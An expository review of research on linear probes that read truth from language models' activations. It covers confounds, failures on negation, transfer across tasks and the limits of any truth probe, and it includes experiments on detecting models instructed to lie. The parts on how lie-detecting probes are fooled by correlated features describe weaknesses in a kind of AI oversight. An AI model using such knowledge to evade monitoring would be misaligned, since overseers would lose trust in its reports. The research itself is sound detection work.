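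Refitting a probe for every condition can also make a model seem to reverse how it encodes truth. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions for deceiving rivals and trained a probe on the ally prompts for each wording. On rival prompts, the AUROCs of these refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. When Jayabahu applied the probe from one reference wording unchanged to the other 14, this frozen probe's AUROCs stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For the wording with the largest gap between the two probes, both classified new ally prompts perfectly, but on the same rival prompts the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

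So most of the apparent reversal came from the probes. This does not show that freezing is better in general. Jayabahu did not try other reference wordings, and in another experiment, on a harder version of the game, a frozen probe fell to 0.282 while refitted probes reached 1.000.

In that harder version, the model has to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In the main experiments the prompt states the bit, so a mixed probe might just read a copy of the input. A stated bit was readable in Gemma-2-9B by layer 4. When the model had to infer the bit, a mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16, then rose to 1.000. This delay is evidence that the probe was not reading a copied token. But the model in this test lied to only some of the rivals, so Jayabahu did not reproduce the main result with an inferred bit.

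### Varying the features separately

Ally prompts contain two of the four combinations of true bit and prescribed answer, and rival prompts supply the other two. Statisticians call an experiment with every combination a full factorial design. Such a design for truth, text probability, agreement and sentiment, each simplified to two levels, has 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

If the effects of the features add up, the average activation in a cell is

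m ± v_truth ± v_probability ± v_agreement ± v_sentiment

with a plus sign for each feature at its high level and a minus sign for the others. Average the eight true cells, average the eight false cells, and subtract. Text probability is high in four cells on each side, so it cancels, and agreement and sentiment cancel in the same way. What remains is exactly 2v_truth. A balanced design makes every r in the formula for d/2 zero, and the difference of means becomes the encoding direction.

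Researchers already balance some features like this. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, each country appears in the false statements in proportion to its frequency in the true ones, so an ending such as "China" carries no information about truth. Their conjunctions join two statements that are each independently true with probability 1/√2, so half of the conjunctions are true. The probes in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) are trained on four balanced classes, which keeps features of the answer alone from predicting the label.

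Mixing two unbalanced datasets can also help. Truth correlates with text probability at 0.85 in the affirmative city statements and at −0.63 in the negated ones. In an equal mixture of the two, the text-probability term in the difference of means would shrink from 0.85 to about 0.11, assuming that text probability varies equally in both sets. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) instead tests on datasets in which truth is anti-correlated with text likelihood, a persona's belief or obedience to instructions.

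A researcher who has labels for all four features doesn't need exactly balanced data. Regressing each activation coordinate on all the labels at once gives every feature's encoding direction. In the two-feature example, this regression returns (1, 0) for truth and (0, 1) for agreement at any correlation below 1. Tiwari and colleagues describe a small version of this method, a probe that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler developed, which regresses activations on truth and polarity together and keeps the truth part.

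Correlated labels make the estimates less precise. With two features whose correlation is r, the variance of the estimate is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. This factor is 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6, and it would be about 10 in Marks and Tegmark's Spanish vocabulary statements, where truth and log-probability have a correlation of 0.95. At a correlation of 1, the variance is infinite. A larger dataset can compensate for any correlation below 1, provided it contains enough statements on which the two labels differ. Jayabahu suggests a minimum of 25. If the labels agree on 80% of statements, collecting 25 that differ takes about 125 statements, and if they agree on 99%, it takes 2,500.

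More data cannot compensate for errors in the labels for the other features. Suppose 10% of the agreement labels in the example are wrong at random. The regression then estimates the truth direction as (1, 0.28), so almost half of the original contamination of 0.6 remains. Such errors are hard to avoid because the labels have to match whatever the model represents as agreement, which a researcher can only guess from outside.

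### Missing cells and interactions

An additive model of four features has five unknown vectors, m and the four encoding directions, so five well-chosen cells can be enough to determine them all. Two cells are enough to determine truth's direction if one is true, the other is false, and they match on every other feature. In general, the available cells determine truth's direction if no weighted sum of the other labels and a constant equals the truth label in every cell.

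The fewer combinations of features the data contain, the more a researcher has to assume. Suppose a researcher cannot find false statements that are probable. Comparing true and false improbable statements still gives an estimate of v_truth, but it applies to probable statements only if truth has the same effect on them, which the data cannot test. If improbable true statements are missing too, every true statement is probable and every false one is improbable, so the effects of truth and text probability cannot be separated.

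Truth would have a different effect in different cells if the features interact. Write t for truth and p for polarity, each 1 or −1, and suppose that

x = m + t v₁ + p v₂ + tp v₃.

Truth moves the activation along v₁ + v₃ in affirmative statements and along v₁ − v₃ in negated ones. If v₁ and v₃ are perpendicular and equally long, these directions are 90 degrees apart. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler reported a pair of truth directions that fits this form, with v₁ as general truth and v₃ as the direction that reverses under negation. The interaction (v₃) can be larger than the general effect (v₁). Poulis and colleagues found that, at layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%.

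A complete design can estimate v₁ and v₃ separately. But v₁ is then an average over affirmative and negated statements, so a researcher who calls it "the" truth direction has chosen to weight the two kinds equally.

Interactions also increase the number of cells required. If any two of the four features may interact, there are 11 unknown vectors, but four cells are enough to find truth's average direction. These are a true and a false cell with the other three features all high, and a true and a false cell with them all low. Truth's interactions add to the true–false difference in the first pair and subtract equally from it in the second, so the average of the two differences is 2v_truth. If all combinations of features may interact, there are 16 unknown vectors, as many as there are cells, and a single empty cell leaves truth's average direction undetermined.

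Some combinations of features will have no labelled examples, however large the budget. A researcher can vary agreement with the user freely by assigning the user's opinions at random, and can use popular misconceptions as examples of false but widely believed statements. But no one can label statements that are true and impossible to verify. A researcher can avoid this problem by inventing the facts, as Jayabahu did with the secret bit. The prompt then has to state or imply the invented fact, so the experiment tests how a model tracks what it has just read, which may differ from how it encodes what it learned in training.

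## Transfer across topics and negation

Few researchers balance every competing feature within one dataset. More often they train a probe on one set of statements and apply it unchanged to another, where truth may go together with different things. This kind of test can eliminate some of the candidates. Suppose the activations encode truth along v_truth and a competing feature along v_other, at right angles to it, and the feature's correlation with truth is r_A in the training set and r_B in the test set. A difference-of-means probe then points along v_truth + r_A v_other. On the test set, the gap between its average score for true statements and its average for false ones is proportional to

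|v_truth|² + r_A r_B |v_other|²

If the feature correlates positively with truth in both datasets, the second term is positive, and a probe that tracked only this feature would also transfer. If the feature is unrelated to truth in the test set, the term is zero. If its correlation changes sign, the term is negative and shifts the scores in the wrong direction. A probe that transfers to several datasets therefore can't be relying mainly on a feature whose correlation with truth vanishes or reverses in one of them. But "widely believed" matches truth in almost every dataset in this section, so transfer between them is no evidence against the probe relying on it.

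### Probes that failed on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 true and false statements on six topics: animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth, using activations from Facebook's language model OPT-6.7B. The probes were small nonlinear neural networks with three hidden layers. Accuracy on the unseen topic was fairly high, which rules out cues that belong to a single topic. But very few of the statements contained a negation, so the probes could still have been detecting any feature that matches truth in affirmative sentences.

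Levinstein and Herrmann tested this by rebuilding the probes on LLaMA-30B and negating some of the statements about companies and scientific facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. Five of the six probes trained only on affirmative statements about other topics did worse than chance on the negations.

Levinstein and Herrmann then made the test much easier. For the negated scientific facts, they added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. The probes still did poorly. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly more general settings.

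Contrast-consistent search did no better when they tested it. They trained probes on statements paired with their negations, and the probes reached a very low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy, where 50% is the lowest score possible with this method. The probes followed the logical rule for negation almost perfectly but distinguished true statements from false ones little better than chance. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can do this.

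If a probe's accuracy is reliably below 50%, what it learned carries over with the opposite sign, whereas accuracy of 50% may mean that nothing carries over.

### Cities, translations and numbers

Marks and Tegmark used simple statements so that gaps in a model's knowledge could not explain a failure. Besides the city statements, they wrote translations and comparisons of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). The city and translation statements each have a second version with "not" ("The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'"), and the comparisons have one with "smaller" in place of "larger". They also joined city statements with "and" or "or", and borrowed three messier datasets from earlier work, including Azaria and Mitchell's company statements. They tested the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, reading activations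 from a middle layer.

The table gives the accuracy of their difference-of-means probes in four of the transfer tests. The last column comes from *How High Is 0.6?*, in which Pranjal Garg trained classifiers on the same statements without a language model, using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters.

| Training statements | Test statements | 13B probe | 70B probe | Wording alone |
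|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 97% | 97% | 49% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 96% | 99% | 50% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 75% | 37% | 35% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 7% | 55% | 0% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the probes learned something general. Comparisons of numbers share almost no vocabulary with Spanish translations, so a classifier based only on wording would do no better than chance. The probes in the second row also succeeded even though the more probable statements among the negated translations tend to be false.

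In the last row, the 13B probe got 93% of the "smaller than" statements wrong. A probe that tracks whether the first number is bigger would get every "larger than" statement right and every "smaller than" statement wrong, because a bigger first number makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. The wording classifier did exactly this, since it could learn which number words tend to come first in true statements.

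Garg also tested the wording classifiers on new statements from their own training dataset. They scored 99% on "larger than" and 97% on "smaller than", so a probe's high score within either dataset is very little evidence about the model. They scored 46% on the city statements and were also near chance on most of the other datasets, though they reached 65% on translations and 62% on one of the borrowed collections.

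For the cities, the feature whose correlation with truth reverses under negation is whether the city and the country belong together, which Marks and Tegmark call "close association". Paris and France belong together in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France". The 70B probe's 37% on negated cities is close to the wording classifier's 35%, but the two results probably have different causes. The wording classifier had memorized pairs from its training data, and the same pairs appeared in the test with the opposite label. It could do no better than chance on pairs it had not seen. A linear probe on activations can classify unseen city statements almost perfectly, so it must be using something the model learned about cities before anyone trained the probe.

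Marks and Tegmark's remedy is to train on statements and their opposites together. In an equal mixture of "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, "the first number is bigger" has no correlation with truth, so it drops out of the difference of means. This improved transfer to the other datasets, even though they don't resemble number comparisons. The effect of adding negated cities is harder to interpret, because most of the improvement was on the negated translations, and the probe may simply have needed examples with "not". With this training data, the 70B difference-of-means probe performed poorly on average across the test sets, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

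Probes generally transferred better in the larger models, though transfer from cities to negated cities was worse in the 70B model than in the 13B model. For the number comparisons, plots of the 7B model's activations showed clusters based on surface details such as the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70B model they separated in the same direction for both. Even so, the 70B probe trained only on "larger than" statements scored 55% on "smaller than" statements. This is about what the formula at the start of this section gives if truth and "the first number is bigger" are equally strong, because r_A r_B = −1 makes the two terms cancel.

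Garg's comparison excludes only what a classifier can learn from the wording of the training statements, so it does not exclude features that depend on what the language model learned from its own training text, such as how familiar a claim is. For example, "The Spanish word 'nariz' means 'nose'" is both true and familiar, and a wording classifier trained only on statements about numbers cannot detect either property.

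### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explain the failures on negated statements with the two directions mentioned earlier, a general one (t_G) and one that reverses under negation (t_P). Write τ for truth and p for polarity, with 1 for true or affirmative and −1 for false or negated. Leaving out noise and anything unrelated to truth, an activation is then

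x = m + τ t_G + τp t_P

Affirmative statements therefore lie at m + τ(t_G + t_P) and negated ones at m + τ(t_G − t_P).

A difference-of-means probe that has seen only affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. Relative to m, it gives a true negated statement the score

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

and a false one the negative of this. The cross terms cancel, so the angle between the two directions makes no difference. The probe reverses on negated statements whenever t_P is longer than t_G. For example, if the directions are perpendicular with lengths 1 and 2, a true affirmative statement scores 5 and a true negated one scores −3.

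Other kinds of linear probe can also reverse on negated statements. Let g be a probe's response to t_G and h its response to t_P. True affirmative statements then score g + h, and true negated ones score g − h. Affirmative training data, however plentiful, constrain only the sum g + h. For example, a probe with g = 4 and h = 1 and a probe with g = 1 and h = 4 give every affirmative statement the same score, but on true negated statements the first scores 3 and the second −3.

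The model may also explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's additional training data helped so little. If a tenth of the training statements are negated, the average of p is 0.8, and a difference-of-means probe points along t_G + 0.8 t_P. This is only slightly closer to t_G than t_G + t_P, the direction it would find with no negated statements. Their probes were neural networks, so the calculation doesn't apply directly, but a small share of negated statements may have had a similarly small effect.

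Training on equal numbers of both kinds of statement removes t_P from the difference of means, but an accurate probe can still point in a direction other than t_G. Without noise, any probe with g greater than the absolute value of h classifies all the statements correctly. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and equally long, this includes every direction in their plane within 45 degrees of t_G.

In a summary of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger reports that their own method, the regression on truth and polarity, was 94% accurate on simple statements. In a harder test of 52 scenarios where Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself lied after some preliminary context, the method reached 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in Llama 2 and Gemma models.

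Bürger and colleagues describe t_P as a polarity-sensitive truth direction, but in the city statements it may simply encode whether the city and the country belong together, since the product τp is 1 exactly when they do. Marks and Tegmark call this feature "close association", and Schouten and Bloem also found it when they used four statements about each city. On this reading, t_P is the feature's encoding direction, and it looks like a second truth direction only because the label "true" matches the feature in affirmative statements.

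### The balance shifts between layers

The stronger of the two directions varies by layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. Their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, then became high in the middle layers. Tests on affirmative statements alone would not have shown a difference between layer 7 and layer 20.

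The strengths of t_P and t_G fit this pattern. The shares of truth-related variance already given for layer 7, about 38% for t_P and 10% for t_G, do not last. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction explains about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explains more and t_P is fading. If the two directions are perpendicular, these shares are proportional to their squared lengths, and the cosine between the truth direction for affirmative statements and the one for negated statements is

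(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

This is −0.58 at layer 7, an angle of about 126 degrees. The angle falls to 90 degrees at layer 12 and continues to shrink as t_G becomes dominant. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar rotation in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions separating true from false statements in cities and negated cities were opposite at layer 6, roughly at right angles around layer 11, and the same by layer 15. They suggest that the model first represents something like close association and only later computes a more abstract feature that correlates with truth in both datasets.

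Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. They also say that probes in the early layers mainly capture polarity. That can't be quite right for a probe trained only on affirmative statements, because their polarity never varies. Such a probe can capture the product τp, so it is probably better described as detecting whether the city and country belong together.

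A layer can contain a general truth direction even when a probe trained on it reverses on negated statements. At layer 7, t_G is weaker than t_P but still present. By the same arithmetic, again ignoring noise, a probe in the plane of the two directions would classify both affirmative and negated statements correctly if it pointed within about 27 degrees of t_G, but training on affirmative statements alone doesn't favor directions in that range. In the later layers, the probes for cities transfer well to negations and conjunctions, although Poulis and colleagues found that harder tasks and added instructions can still disrupt transfer.

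### Features that nobody varied

Negation is one of many features that could reverse a probe. The exclusive or (XOR) of two yes/no features is true when exactly one of them is true. For instance, the product τp is the XOR of "true" and "negated". In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), Sam Marks describes a claim by Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that if a language model represents two features linearly, it also represents their XOR linearly, even when the XOR has no obvious use. Marks thought this very implausible, ran experiments to refute it, and found that Shah was right.

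The claim is surprising because a model can represent two features linearly without representing their XOR linearly. If each feature has its own direction, the four combinations of their values form the corners of a parallelogram. The XOR is true at two opposite corners and false at the other two, so no straight line separates the two pairs. To represent the XOR linearly, the model has to move one pair along a third direction. The number of XORs also grows quickly with the number of features. 20 features have about a million, counting XORs of three or more features. Marks considers this growth as an argument against the claim, but notes that the XORs might be a by-product of other useful computation, in which case they need not use extra capacity.

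Every feature that stays constant in a truth probe's training data creates another label that fits the data as well as truth does. A reader of Bürger's summary gave the example of French. If all the training statements are in English, "true XOR French" has the same value as "true" on every one of them, but the opposite value on French statements. As with negation, a difference-of-means probe trained on English statements reverses on French ones if the direction for the XOR is longer than the direction for truth. If it is shorter, the probe keeps the right sign, but its direction is still a mixture of the two. Successful transfer to French would therefore show that the truth direction is the longer one, but not that the probe's direction is truth alone.

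The reader asked whether t_G itself might be a combination of this kind. Bürger agreed that it might, since nobody can test every change of distribution, but pointed out that t_G had worked on new topics, new types of statement, other final tokens such as an exclamation mark, and the lies in the 52 scenarios.

Nor does the two-direction model say which feature is basic and which is the XOR. Write a for τp, so that a is 1 when the city and country belong together. Then τ equals ap, and the equation for the activation becomes

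x = m + a t_P + ap t_G

Now association keeps its sign under negation, and truth changes sign. Both equations describe the same activations. A commenter on Marks's post similarly points out that the original idea behind contrast-consistent search treats truth as a basic feature, although truth is an XOR in the contrast pairs. In the city statements, t_G is the truth direction because the researcher labelled both affirmative and negated statements, and those labels match τ rather than a.

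## Transfer across tasks, prompts and contexts

Statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary are easy to check because a model only has to recall a fact or two. Most uses of a truth probe would involve harder material, such as exam answers, summaries, arithmetic or claims made in the middle of a conversation. Some probes transfer to this material, but the accuracy of others falls almost to chance when the model has to count past two.

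### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, began by reproducing a typical failure of probes to transfer to new datasets. They trained a logistic regression probe on LLaMA2-7b-chat's activations for TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA answers but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave higher accuracy on those eight datasets, at 63%.

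They then collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. They trained on 41 and tested on the other eight, which came from three tasks absent from the training data: answering questions from memory, summarizing articles and completing sentences. The difference-of-means probe averaged 70.5%, compared with 64.8% for asking the model and 60.9% for a threshold on the answer's text probability. On Mistral-7B, the probe reached 77.1%, compared with 64.3% for text probability.

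Adding datasets helped much more than enlarging them, and ten examples from each worked about as well as 800. The difference-of-means formula may explain this. Suppose a competing feature's correlation with truth is either 0.6 or -0.6 in each dataset, at random. A probe trained on 41 datasets of equal size reflects the average of these correlations, which is typically about 0.6/√41, or 0.09, in magnitude. Adding examples from the same datasets makes the estimate of each correlation more precise but doesn't make the correlations cancel. Adding datasets also doesn't remove a feature whose correlation with truth has the same sign in all of them.

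A probe could work on all its training tasks even if the model encoded truth along a different direction in each one, because the probe's direction could be the sum of those directions. Such a sum would have no reason to work on new kinds of task, so the 70% result on them is evidence that the tasks share something.

A probe may transfer between datasets because they share a feature other than truth. When a dataset had no wrong answers, Liu and colleagues mostly used GPT-4-turbo to write convincing ones, and took the correct answers from the dataset. A probe that detected GPT-4's style could therefore transfer too. Adding examples from the test datasets to the training data raised logistic regression's accuracy on the two summarization datasets from 64% to 90% and from 81% to 96%, so the summaries may contain such cues.

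### From simple statements to exam questions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that whether a probe generalizes depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting an AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on no topics for Llama-2-7B, four each for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for the instruction-tuned 70B model.

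This standard is easy to meet, and Bao and colleagues tested only one layer of each model. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found that the general and the reversing truth directions were equally strong at that layer in the instruction-tuned version. A weaker model might form a general direction at a layer that Bao and colleagues didn't test.

To check that the probes weren't creating the separation themselves, they also replaced Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights with random ones. On statements about animals, the probes' AUROCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

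Probes trained on simple statements transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", to MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and to TriviaQA. On MMLU, they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU. This is hard to explain if exam questions have their own truth direction, because the probes trained on MMLU should then have done better. Putting wrong examples in the prompt made almost no difference, so the probes were responding to the final answer rather than the general reliability of the text.

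For TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B generated 20 answers to each question, and 55.3% of all the answers were correct. One of the probes accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, so only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct. The probe is a useful filter, but text probability might do the same, since a model's less probable answers also tend to be wrong more often. Bao and colleagues think the probes capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs.

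### What a failed transfer can mean

When a probe fails on a new task, training a second probe on that task helps explain why. If the second probe also fails, the model may not have computed the answer, or may not represent it in a form the probe can read. If the second probe succeeds, the first may have learned a different feature, the model may represent truth differently in the new task, or the original training data may not have been sufficient to identify the truth direction.

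In the last case, the probe can seem to no longer detect truth at all. Suppose its average scores for true and false statements differ by 2 in both tasks, but in the new task, features that never varied during training give the scores within each class a standard deviation of 10. The AUROC in the new task is then only 0.56, even though the model encodes truth the same way in both.

A new task can also shift every score by the same amount. This leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a probe with a fixed threshold may classify every statement as true. Liu and colleagues used a fixed threshold, so a shift could explain part of the fall from 82% to 54%.

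### The correctness of a model's own answers

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct. Classifiers trained on different tasks had little similarity and did not transfer. When a penalty forced most of their weights to zero, classifiers for different tasks used almost entirely different coordinates. Combining several classifiers did not solve the transfer problem, probably because the activations form a separate cluster for each task.

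*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports similar geometry in five models. It compares correctness directions for school science questions, biology exam questions and TruthfulQA. No two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most similarities were within 0.17 of zero.

These angles are limited evidence that the probes read different features, because probes at right angles can read the same feature, as Roger's twenty probes may have done. A sparsity penalty also keeps only some of the coordinates that carry similar information, and small differences between datasets can change which ones it keeps. The failure to transfer is stronger evidence, because probes that read the same feature should work on each other's tasks even if they are perpendicular.

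However, whether a model answered correctly is a different label from whether a statement is true. If a model confidently gives a wrong answer, its activations may represent that answer as true, so a perfect probe for what the model takes to be true would miss the mistake. A classifier that predicts mistakes needs other clues, such as the difficulty of the question or the model's uncertainty, which could easily differ between a biology exam and a list of misconceptions. A feature other than truth is therefore a likely explanation for the results, which provide little evidence about truth directions for statements that the model only reads.

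*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that such probes fail to generalize across tasks but may transfer between tasks that require similar skills. This could be because the probes detect signs of difficulty that those tasks share, or because the model encodes truth differently for each skill. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers another possibility, that general and domain-specific directions coexist.

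### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues kept the subject matter fixed and made the statements harder to check. The table gives the share of activation variance that lies along each task's own probe direction at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | Example | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | 17.0% |
| Counting among two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | 3.3% |
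| Counting among five cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." | 1.1% |
| One arithmetic operation | "37 + 15 = 52." | 1.0% |
| Three arithmetic operations | "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13." | 0.5% |

A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-city probe's failure is not due to the model being unable to do the task. Their conclusion is only partly convincing, because 0.82 is well below the nearly perfect scores for simple facts. A model that only estimated the count could reject a wildly wrong number but miss a small error.

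The first probe may also have learned a different feature, whether all the cities are in the named country. A model can check the two-city statement without counting, by confirming that both cities are in France. But this feature would be little use on lists that mix several countries. This fits the finding that probes trained on each list length performed worse as soon as the list had three cities, while performance changed little with four or five.

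A probe can fail on harder arithmetic even when it is trained on it. In one prompt format, a probe trained on three-operation expressions had an AUROC of 0.59 on new expressions of the same kind. The simplest explanation is that the model had not finished the calculation by the end of the expression, but longer statements could also be harder for a probe to classify for other reasons. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may fail at a different level of difficulty.

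Arithmetic doesn't seem to have a completely separate truth direction. A probe trained on one-operation expressions averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on the simple factual statements, including negations and conjunctions. A shared direction can therefore appear when the model is able to do the calculation.

### Asking before the statement

Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simple factual statements, the probe directions with this prompt were almost perpendicular to those for the bare statements. The probe directions for different versions of the question were closely aligned, whether the prompt asked for "true" or "false" or for "yes" or "no".

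Changing the final colon to a full stop made little difference. But when Poulis and colleagues removed "Answer" and kept the question, the directions again closely matched those for bare statements. At "Answer:", the model is about to give a verdict, and the probe may be detecting that verdict rather than the statement's truth. The correct verdict always matches the truth in this dataset, so the labels can't distinguish these possibilities. Asking "Is the following wrong?" would distinguish them, because the correct answer to a false statement would then be "yes".

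Putting the meaningless sentence "Green table running bright." before the statement and "Answer:" after it also rotated the direction, though less than real questions did. Some of the rotation must therefore come from the extra text rather than from an upcoming verdict. The nonsense sentence barely changed transfer between tasks, whereas real questions raised the AUROC of probes trained on two-operation arithmetic and tested on simple facts to 0.96. We would expect this improvement if the model prepares the same kind of verdict in both tasks.

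### Typos and translations

Haller and colleagues added typos to true and false statements, reordered the words in the style of Yoda, or translated the statements into French or Spanish. Unlike in most transfer tests, they trained a new probe for each change and tested it on statements changed in the same way. They measured how unfamiliar the wording was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the text a low probability.

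Probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct initially had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on simple statements, but both the probes and the model's own true-or-false judgements got worse as perplexity rose. Translation lowered the AUROC even though it barely changed the perplexity. Losses varied between models, with almost none for Gemma-3 4B and the largest for Llama 3.1 70B.

With the new wording, the activations seem to contain less readable information about truth, either because the model recognizes fewer of the claims or because it spreads the information out differently. Each probe was trained on the new wording, so this loss cannot come from a probe that learned the wrong feature from the original wording. It also cannot come from a rotated encoding, because a newly trained probe could find the new direction.

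Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge itself is brittle. They found a similar decline for exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording, but we don't know whether it could still answer them after the changes. Some changes may also have destroyed the information needed, since a typo can make a name unrecognizable.

Their nonlinear probe performed as well on negated statements as on affirmative ones, which suggests that the earlier probes failed on negation because of their training data, not because the activations lacked the information.

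### Premises in the context

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a probe's score for a statement changes sensibly when other statements come before it. In one dataset, the model reads a school science question, some premises labelled correct, and a proposed answer. A supporting premise should raise the answer's score, a contradicting one should lower it, and an irrelevant one should leave it unchanged.

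For Llama2-7b, a logistic regression probe trained without premises gave supported answers an average probability of 0.78 and contradicted answers 0.24. But replacing the premises with random characters shifted the probe's scores from their no-premise values about 1.04 times as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises shifted them 0.90 times as much. For a probe trained on examples with premises, these ratios were lower, at 0.52 for random characters and 0.58 for unrelated premises.

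The first probe's training examples had nothing between the question and the proposed answer, so they did not determine how the probe should respond to text there. The ratios fell after training with premises, which supports this explanation. But they stayed well above zero, and they fell partly because real premises now moved the scores more, so the explanation doesn't account for the whole effect.

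Schouten and colleagues also used descriptions of pictures that the model wasn't given. The model can't determine whether "The children are wet" is true without a description, so a "true" label here means that the statement follows from the text. In single-sentence datasets, truth in the world and truth according to the text are hard to distinguish. They differ when a prompt calls a true premise "incorrect", and in that case the later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo-7B tended to follow the prompt more than those of the base version.

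When the premises' activations in Llama2-13b were moved towards "false" along the probe directions, the probability of supported answers fell by up to about ten percentage points, and that of contradicted answers rose. Later processing is therefore sensitive to these directions, but the directions may still mix truth with other features.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma) compared truth directions with and without context in four models. The directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers but converged in middle layers. Some of the disagreement about context may therefore depend on which layer researchers read.

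### What counts as "not true"

*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) changed only the labels used to train a truth probe. The researchers used activations from 16 models for true statements, false statements, fictional statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and synthetic statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They first trained a probe to separate true statements from all the others, then trained another with the synthetic statements also labelled as true.

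This changed the predictions for 4.8% of the true statements about cities, 12.2% of those about medicines and 40.6% of those about word definitions. For word definitions, the new direction was often almost perpendicular to the old one. Treating the fictional statements as true changed fewer than 10% of predictions in every domain.

Dies and colleagues interpret the changes as weaknesses in how the models represent truth. However, a large rotation can occur even if truth has a stable axis. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and synthetic ones at (0, 3), with equal numbers of each. The difference of means points along (1, −1) when synthetic statements count as not true and along (1, 1) when they count as true. These directions are 90 degrees apart even though the activations are the same. The second labeling defines a different feature, closer to "not known to be false".

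In this toy example, both probes still classify every true statement correctly, so it can't fully explain the changed predictions. The groups probably also overlap. Even before any relabelling, the probes missed about 30% of the true word definitions, compared with 6% of the true city statements. Many of the definitions involve rare words, so the models may not have known whether those definitions were correct.

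### A sentence about the probe itself

In *Truth is not a direction*, Abel Jansma argues that no probe can classify every sentence correctly, however good the model or the training data. The argument adapts Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences.

*Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (2020) gives a short proof that no formula of arithmetic can define which sentences of arithmetic are true. The proof gives every sentence a number and assumes that some formula Γ holds for exactly the numbers of the true sentences. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence λ is true exactly when Γ does not hold for λ's number. But by assumption, Γ holds for that number exactly when λ is true. So λ would be true exactly when it is not true, which is impossible.

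Jansma's version for probes is "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe classifies this sentence as true, the sentence is false, and if the probe classifies it as false, the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong either way. The sentence itself is not paradoxical, because running the probe settles whether it is true. A contradiction arises only if one assumes that the probe is always right.

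Allowing scores between 0 and 1 helps with the simplest case, "This sentence is not true." If its truth value is x, then x = 1 − x, so a score of 0.5 is consistent. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" still leads to a contradiction, because a score of 0.5 or more makes it false and a lower score makes it true.

Jansma tested a truth probe for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 examples, on self-referring paradoxes. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 new ordinary sentences, but its scores for the paradoxes followed no clear pattern. It correctly classified "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone was not the problem.

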